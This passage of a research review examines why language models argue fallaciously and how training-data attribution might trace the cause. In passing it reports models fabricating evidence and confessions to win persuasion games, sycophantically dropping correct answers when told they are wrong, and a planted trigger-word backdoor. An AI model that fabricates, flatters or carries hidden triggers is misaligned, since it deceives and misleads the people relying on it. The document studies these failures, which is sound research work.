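The 2025 preprint of the study describes 51 debates. In 38, a person debated a model on a topic of their choice, and in the other 13 both sides were models. Most of the models followed formal debate rules, which specify when a speaker may make, challenge or withdraw a claim. To test the effect on an audience, de Wynter and Yuan played audio versions of the transcripts to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know that a model was involved said they had changed their position 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 to 35 per cent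 for those who knew. These figures are very rough because there were only 15 listeners.

Five professional annotators then assessed the arguments. Their criteria included whether an argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and whether they made the conclusion more likely. The last criterion is close to a test of whether the argument is a fallacy. The annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.86.

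Four other models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, did the same task. Their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question, and the best average was only 0.3. GPT-4o did best at judging whether the reasons were relevant and consistent. Phi-3.5 did no better than chance at judging whether the reasons supported the conclusion. The models tended to repeat the same label, and often labelled an argument as giving no reasons when the annotators thought it did.

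The models' verdicts were also inconsistent. Annotators gave the most points for arguments to the side they chose as the winner 73 per cent of the time. The models did so 55 per cent of the time on average, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did so less than 40 per cent of the time. But Phi-3.5 scored 71 per cent despite its poor agreement with the annotators, so a consistent judge doesn't necessarily understand the debate.

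De Wynter and Yuan conclude that successful argument doesn't require understanding. Their experiment doesn't quite show this. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo debated, but the researchers used different models to assess the arguments, to prevent models from favouring their own, so we don't know whether the successful debaters would have failed the test of understanding. A model can also disagree with human labels because it interprets the instructions differently, and two of the models often failed to follow the required format.

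Other tests give a more favourable picture. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) reports that models matched people at telling strong arguments from weak ones in debates that people had voted on. That task may only require predicting what people find convincing, which a model can do without recognising which arguments are sound. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in a debate without being told which ones supported or attacked each other. Their rankings partly matched those of a formal method that uses these links, but the results depended heavily on the length of the debate, the order of the arguments and the size of the model.

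If persuasion doesn't require understanding, that would help explain why rewarding models for persuasion doesn't make their arguments sounder. A model that can't judge whether its reasons support its conclusion can still learn which reasons persuade people. The hypothesis of Mouchel and colleagues, that models argue illogically because they don't understand fallacies, could then be true of many models even though their training rewarded them for being convincing. Improving their understanding might not remove the fallacies, much as better detection didn't remove the misaligned tactics in the Old Bailey games.

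## Tracing errors to training data and designing a decisive test

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a given output more likely. Researchers can use it to look for the particular texts that led a model to argue badly, which comparing rewards or training stages doesn't identify. The methods often find relevant texts, but they aren't reliable enough to establish where fallacies come from. Training models with and without each suspected source would be a much better test, though an expensive one.

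### From retraining to influence functions

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Suppose a model writes that a new bus route caused a crime wave, and we suspect that it learned this argument from a letter to a newspaper. Retraining without the letter would show how much less likely the model becomes to make the argument. But we would have to retrain the model for each text we suspected, and a corpus contains many millions of texts.

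Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, start by giving one training example slightly more weight. Let θ stand for the trained model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on a text z, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training minimises the average loss over n examples. If example z gets extra weight ε, the parameters move by a small amount Δθ to a new minimum, where approximately

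H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Solving this gives Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). The loss on another text z′, here the argument about the bus route, then changes by ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on z′:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The two ∇L terms are gradients. Each is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss on one text rises as that parameter increases. The ᵀ turns the first list into a row, so the whole product is a single number. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts one example's gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the rest of the data hardly constrains the model.

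A negative influence means extra weight on z lowers the loss on z′, so z makes the argument more likely. Researchers call such an example helpful, even if it helps to produce a fallacy. A positive influence means z makes the argument less likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, so helpful examples get positive scores. Whichever sign a method uses, a "high-scoring" text is normally helpful.

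Suppose a model has a single parameter, the gradients are −3 for the letter and −2 for the argument, and H is 4. The influence is −(−2) × (1/4) × (−3), or −1.5. Removing one of n training examples is equivalent to changing its weight by −1/n. With 1,000 examples, removing the letter would raise the loss on the argument by about 0.0015. This would make the argument only about 0.15 per cent less likely, so one text may matter very little even in a tiny corpus.

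The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and their loss has a more complicated shape, so the Hessian H may have no usable inverse. A common remedy is to replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation of H that never curves downwards and λI adds a small constant along the diagonal. For a model with a billion parameters, H also has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it further. Because of these difficulties, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, interprets a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without the sentence would do.

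### What a high score would prove

If the letter scored highly for the bus-route argument, that would be evidence that it pushed the model towards writing that argument. But the argument has a topic, a vocabulary and a tone as well as a false cause, so a council report could score highly just because it discusses bus routes. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing a sound version of the same argument and subtracting its score from that of the fallacious version, as Sindlinger and colleagues do with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A training text that is relevant only because it discusses buses should then score near zero.

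Even after this subtraction, a high-scoring text might not contain a fallacy. It could be an article that quotes the false cause to criticise it, or a sound causal argument with a similar structure. The second case would fit Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's view that models can learn bad inferences from good ones.

A low score doesn't show that a text played no part in the error, either. If 10,000 letters make the same mistake, removing one leaves 9,999 examples of it, so each letter may score close to zero even though together they are responsible. A high score for a pretraining text also doesn't count against the reward explanation. In the ideal formula for reward training, the starting model and the reward each add a term to an output's log-odds, so the text may have supplied an argument that would have stayed rare without the reward.

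Searching the corpus for matching words takes far fewer resources and is a sensible way to look for an argument that a model copied, but it is poor at finding a pattern that the model learned. A search for the bus-route argument would return other texts about buses and crime, including some that reject the connection. It would miss the speaker who credits a vitamin for never having had the flu, who makes the same inference in different words. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence against imitation.

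*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found that BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, often matched training examples because they contained the same boilerplate instructions. Methods based on gradients or on a text's overall meaning were better at grouping examples with similar structure but different wording.

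### Do the methods find the right texts?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on models whose training data they controlled. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each one, they trained one model on the full corpus and another without the relevant sentences, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences probably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. The high-ranking sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern. How often they did varied with the pattern, the size of the model and the method.

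Fallacies would be harder to study in this way, because no program can reliably find every false-cause argument the way it can find nearly every sentence that contains "himself". The design also requires particular sentences to carry the pattern, but a habit of overgeneralising might come from thousands of texts that are each unobjectionable.

Ordinary influence functions also tend to favour texts that share words with the output. To avoid this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient of the loss on one output with the gradient of a direction inside the model that represents a trait, like the sycophancy direction Yang and colleagues used. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and made some remarks about identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking,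 while the new method traced it to themes like historical oppression and conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining, which is the right test. They used four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmful or faulty, and had a language model rate how "evil" the trained models' answers were. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the ratings substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent sometimes produced a model with higher evil ratings than training on the full dataset. The results for sycophancy were broadly similar.

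Two simpler methods skip the Hessian and measure how closely an example's activations match the trait. They took 57 and 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. They worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but the fastest method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of maths solutions with logical mistakes. Of the four datasets, this one is the closest to fallacies, because its faults are in the reasoning rather than in an obviously harmful topic. Even there, the researchers traced evil and sycophancy, not bad reasoning. Tracing fallacies would require a direction for unsound inference, and false causes and hasty generalisations may not share one.

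Attribution can also target a simplified description of how a model makes a decision. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did this for refusals by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They approximated the model's tendency to refuse as a weighted sum of 75 internal features, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the weights in that sum. This can reveal side effects. For example, training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups. A similar analysis of persuasion might show that training on confident arguments also makes a model more likely to make causal claims.

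However, the approximation predicted refusals correctly only 64 to 70 per cent of the time in three tests. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50 to 68 per cent of the time. Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model without examples that the method had flagged and a reviewer had judged misdirected. Accuracy rose from 79.5 to 84 per cent, a difference of only nine responses out of 200. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with removing random examples, and that they trained each version only once.

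### When no small set of examples is to blame

Attribution may fail because no small set of texts is responsible for the error. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. Preference training raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 12 to 32 per cent. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect for OLMo 3 with other questions and objections, so the importance of a training stage can depend heavily on the test.

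Nothing in the preference data looked like this behaviour. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. The researchers then removed the 60,000 examples that an attribution method ranked highest, but this had little effect on sycophancy. Yet in an earlier study, using the same method to remove only 30,000 examples had eliminated 63 per cent of a different unwanted behaviour.

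The cause was a difference between the models that wrote the responses. For nearly half of the data, a large Qwen model had written the preferred responses and a small one the rejected responses. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this part of the data alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on the same responses, so that the small model's became the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6 per cent, which showed that the labels caused the difference. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses, without the rejected ones for contrast, produced less than half of the increase.

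Fallacies could spread in the same way. If the model that writes the preferred arguments commits more fallacies than the model that writes the rejected ones, a third model trained on pairs of their arguments might acquire the habit even when neither argument in any pair is fallacious. This source doesn't fit very well under either "imitating human fallacies" or "rewarding fallacious arguments". Swapping the preferred and rejected labels could reveal it even though reading the data wouldn't.

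### Data that the model generates itself

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so attribution could in principle trace an invented confession in an Old Bailey game to earlier games in which inventing evidence earned a reward. That would help explain why inventing evidence became more common, but not why the model did it in those earlier games.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a model a behavior when those rollouts are already known. The evaluation, BehaviorTrace, trains a small Qwen model to reply "QZXBT" when a prompt contains the nonsense word "frobnitz". Ten examples first taught the model a weak association. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some of the early rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the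 rollouts with the bonus lowered the rate of the planted reply by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

The attribution methods identified the responsible rollouts more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the planted reply, worked slightly better in two of three runs. The attribution methods mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something, and within those steps they did no better than chance.

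Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.62 for the second run, but only 0.53 when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same checkpoint. Only the gradient of the planted word gave a consistent signal. This is promising for behaviours tied to particular words, but a false-cause fallacy can extend over several sentences and use almost any vocabulary. Nautiyal studied one planted word in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and fallacies in persuasion would probably be harder to trace.

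### Whether the methods agree

Attribution methods often disagree with each other, which makes their individual weaknesses matter more. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods drew on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's representation of the text, or shared words. The researchers tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75 per cent accurate only between methods that used the same kind of information. Among methods that used different kinds, only those based on shared words and those based on a separate model's representation predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy.

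A researcher who attributes a model's fallacies to forum posts might therefore find a different source with another method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Their comparison doesn't show which method is right, because methods can also give the same wrong answer.

None of these studies traced a fallacy in a persuasive argument to training data. The closest behaviour any of them examined is sycophancy. For now, attribution may be most useful for suggesting which texts are worth removing in an experiment.

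### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would independently vary the training text, the reward and the use of written reasoning, with two settings for each, which gives eight conditions. Half of the models would learn from ordinary text and half from text without fallacious arguments. The filter has to cover both the pretraining and the instruction-tuning text, because Wei and colleagues' clean examples left the pretraining text unchanged. The ordinary corpus should lose the same amount of argumentative text, chosen at random, so that the two corpora differ only in the fallacies.

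Some copies of each model would then skip reward training, while others would be rewarded for changing a receiver's belief. The receiver should have the evidence, since otherwise the models may mainly learn to fabricate. Half of the models in each group would reason in writing before they argue, both in any reward training and in the final test. A useful control group would be rewarded for moving the receiver's belief towards what the evidence supports.

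All the models should defend the same assigned positions on the same topics, because an unfamiliar topic or a false position can by itself lead to bad arguments. People who don't know which model wrote each argument should check the fallacy labels and count fabrications separately.

Suppose that the experiment gives the following fallacy rates for models that don't reason in writing. All the numbers are invented.

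| | No reward | Persuasion reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 20% | 45% |
| Filtered text | 8% | ? |

With ordinary training text, the reward raises the odds of a fallacy from 0.25 to 0.82, a factor of 3.27. If the effects of data and reward add on the log-odds scale, the reward should also multiply the filtered model's odds by 3.27. That would raise them from 0.087 to 0.285, or a rate of about 22 per cent.

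A result near 22 per cent would mean that the text and the reward both cause fallacies and that neither changes the other's effect. A result near 8 per cent would mean that the reward adds fallacies only when the fallacious text is in the training data. A result near 45 per cent would mean that the reward restores the fallacies even without the removed text, so cleaning the corpus gives no lasting protection.

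If the result had been 33 per cent, the reward would have had a stronger effect, on the log-odds scale, on the model trained on filtered text. It would have multiplied the odds by 5.7 with filtered text and by 3.3 with ordinary text. The effects of the corpus and the reward could easily be mistaken for independent, because the reward would have added 25 percentage points with either corpus.

Even a rate of 45 per cent wouldn't show that the reward created fallacies from nothing, because the filtered model already produces them 8 per cent of the time before the reward is applied. Long training with a weak penalty for departing from the starting model could raise both models to the same level. Testing checkpoints during training and using a stricter filter to bring the starting rate closer to zero would help.

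The experiment would have to be large. With 400 arguments in each condition, sampling error alone would give the prediction of 22 per cent a 95 per cent range of about 15 to 31 per cent. That would rule out 45 per cent but might not rule out 33. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty, so each condition would need several runs. In Nautiyal's three runs with identical settings, the planted reply appeared in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of tests.

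Labelling errors can also create a false result. A judge that is right 86 per cent of the time, like the one in the calculation for GPT-4, would give about 28, 20 and 46 per cent for the known rates of 20, 8 and 45 per cent. The researchers would then predict 35 per cent for the fourth condition, but the judge would give 30 per cent for a true rate of 22. They might conclude that filtering weakens the effect of the reward, even though the two are independent. They could correct for this by having people check a random sample from every condition.

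The researchers can use the models that reason in writing to test the remaining explanation, hasty inference. Suppose written reasoning halves the fallacy rates without a reward, from 20 to 10 per cent and from 8 to 4 per cent, but lowers the rate with a reward only from 45 to 43 per cent. Hasty inference would then plausibly explain about half of the original fallacies, but not most of those the reward added. The researchers should also ask each model separately whether its arguments are sound.

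### Practical obstacles

The filter is the weakest part of this design. A text that criticises a fallacy usually quotes it, so a filter may remove the criticism along with the fallacy. If the fallacy rate then stayed the same, either fallacious text doesn't matter or losing the criticism cancelled out the benefit of removing the fallacies. A third corpus, which removes fallacious arguments but keeps criticism of them, could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to check that the filter could tell the two kinds of text apart.

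Language models also flag fallacies where there are none. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), a test of nine models, reports that they tended to do this, and that models designed for reasoning often raised more false alarms than the others. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better, but even moderate error rates would matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 passages contain a fallacy, and that a filter catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. It would remove 80 fallacious passages and 180 sound ones. If those sound passages were mostly forceful or emotional, the filtered model might argue differently because it had seen less forceful writing rather than fewer fallacies. Removing random passages from the ordinary corpus wouldn't control for that.

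A model might still produce fallacies even if a filter removed every fallacious argument from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. In another experiment they describe, models learned a pattern from direct examples but not from indirect evidence. Nobody knows which result better predicts how models learn fallacies.

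Instead of deleting text, researchers could have a language model rewrite each fallacious argument as a sound one. But the findings of Blank and colleagues suggest that synthetic text can pass on the habits of the model that wrote it, even when every example looks neutral. If that model had been through preference training, the "filtered" corpus might contain traces of the reward that the experiment is supposed to keep separate. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers could have the same model rewrite a matching share of the ordinary corpus while keeping its fallacies. Both corpora would then contain the model's habits, although this wouldn't remove their effect on the overall fallacy rate.

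Cost will probably limit the experiment to small models. Running all eight conditions three times takes only six pretraining runs, three for each corpus, because conditions that share a corpus can start from copies of the same pretrained models. But pretraining a large model six times would still be extremely expensive. A small model may write too incoherently to persuade anyone, or argue badly in ways that larger models don't. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with mathematical text, model size changed which habit reinforcement learning amplified, so the result for the fourth condition might not hold at a larger scale.

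Continuing to train two copies of an existing open model, one on fallacious arguments and the other on sound versions of the same arguments, would take less compute. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek et al., 2026) offers a precedent. It studied how training text changes models' reasoning about animal welfare and found that text making moral judgments shifted the models more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios. This kind of experiment could show that fallacious text can cause fallacies, but not that it caused the ones already in the model's arguments. Showing that would require removing such text from the training data.

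Most training data is private, so outsiders can't filter the corpus behind a leading commercial model or apply influence functions to it. For the same reason, Blank and colleagues could study only the OLMo and Tülu families. Yang and colleagues argue that their work shows the value of open data and training recipes. Results from open models would be informative, but commercial developers use different data and rewards, and might get a different number in the fourth condition. Only those developers could run the full experiment on their models.
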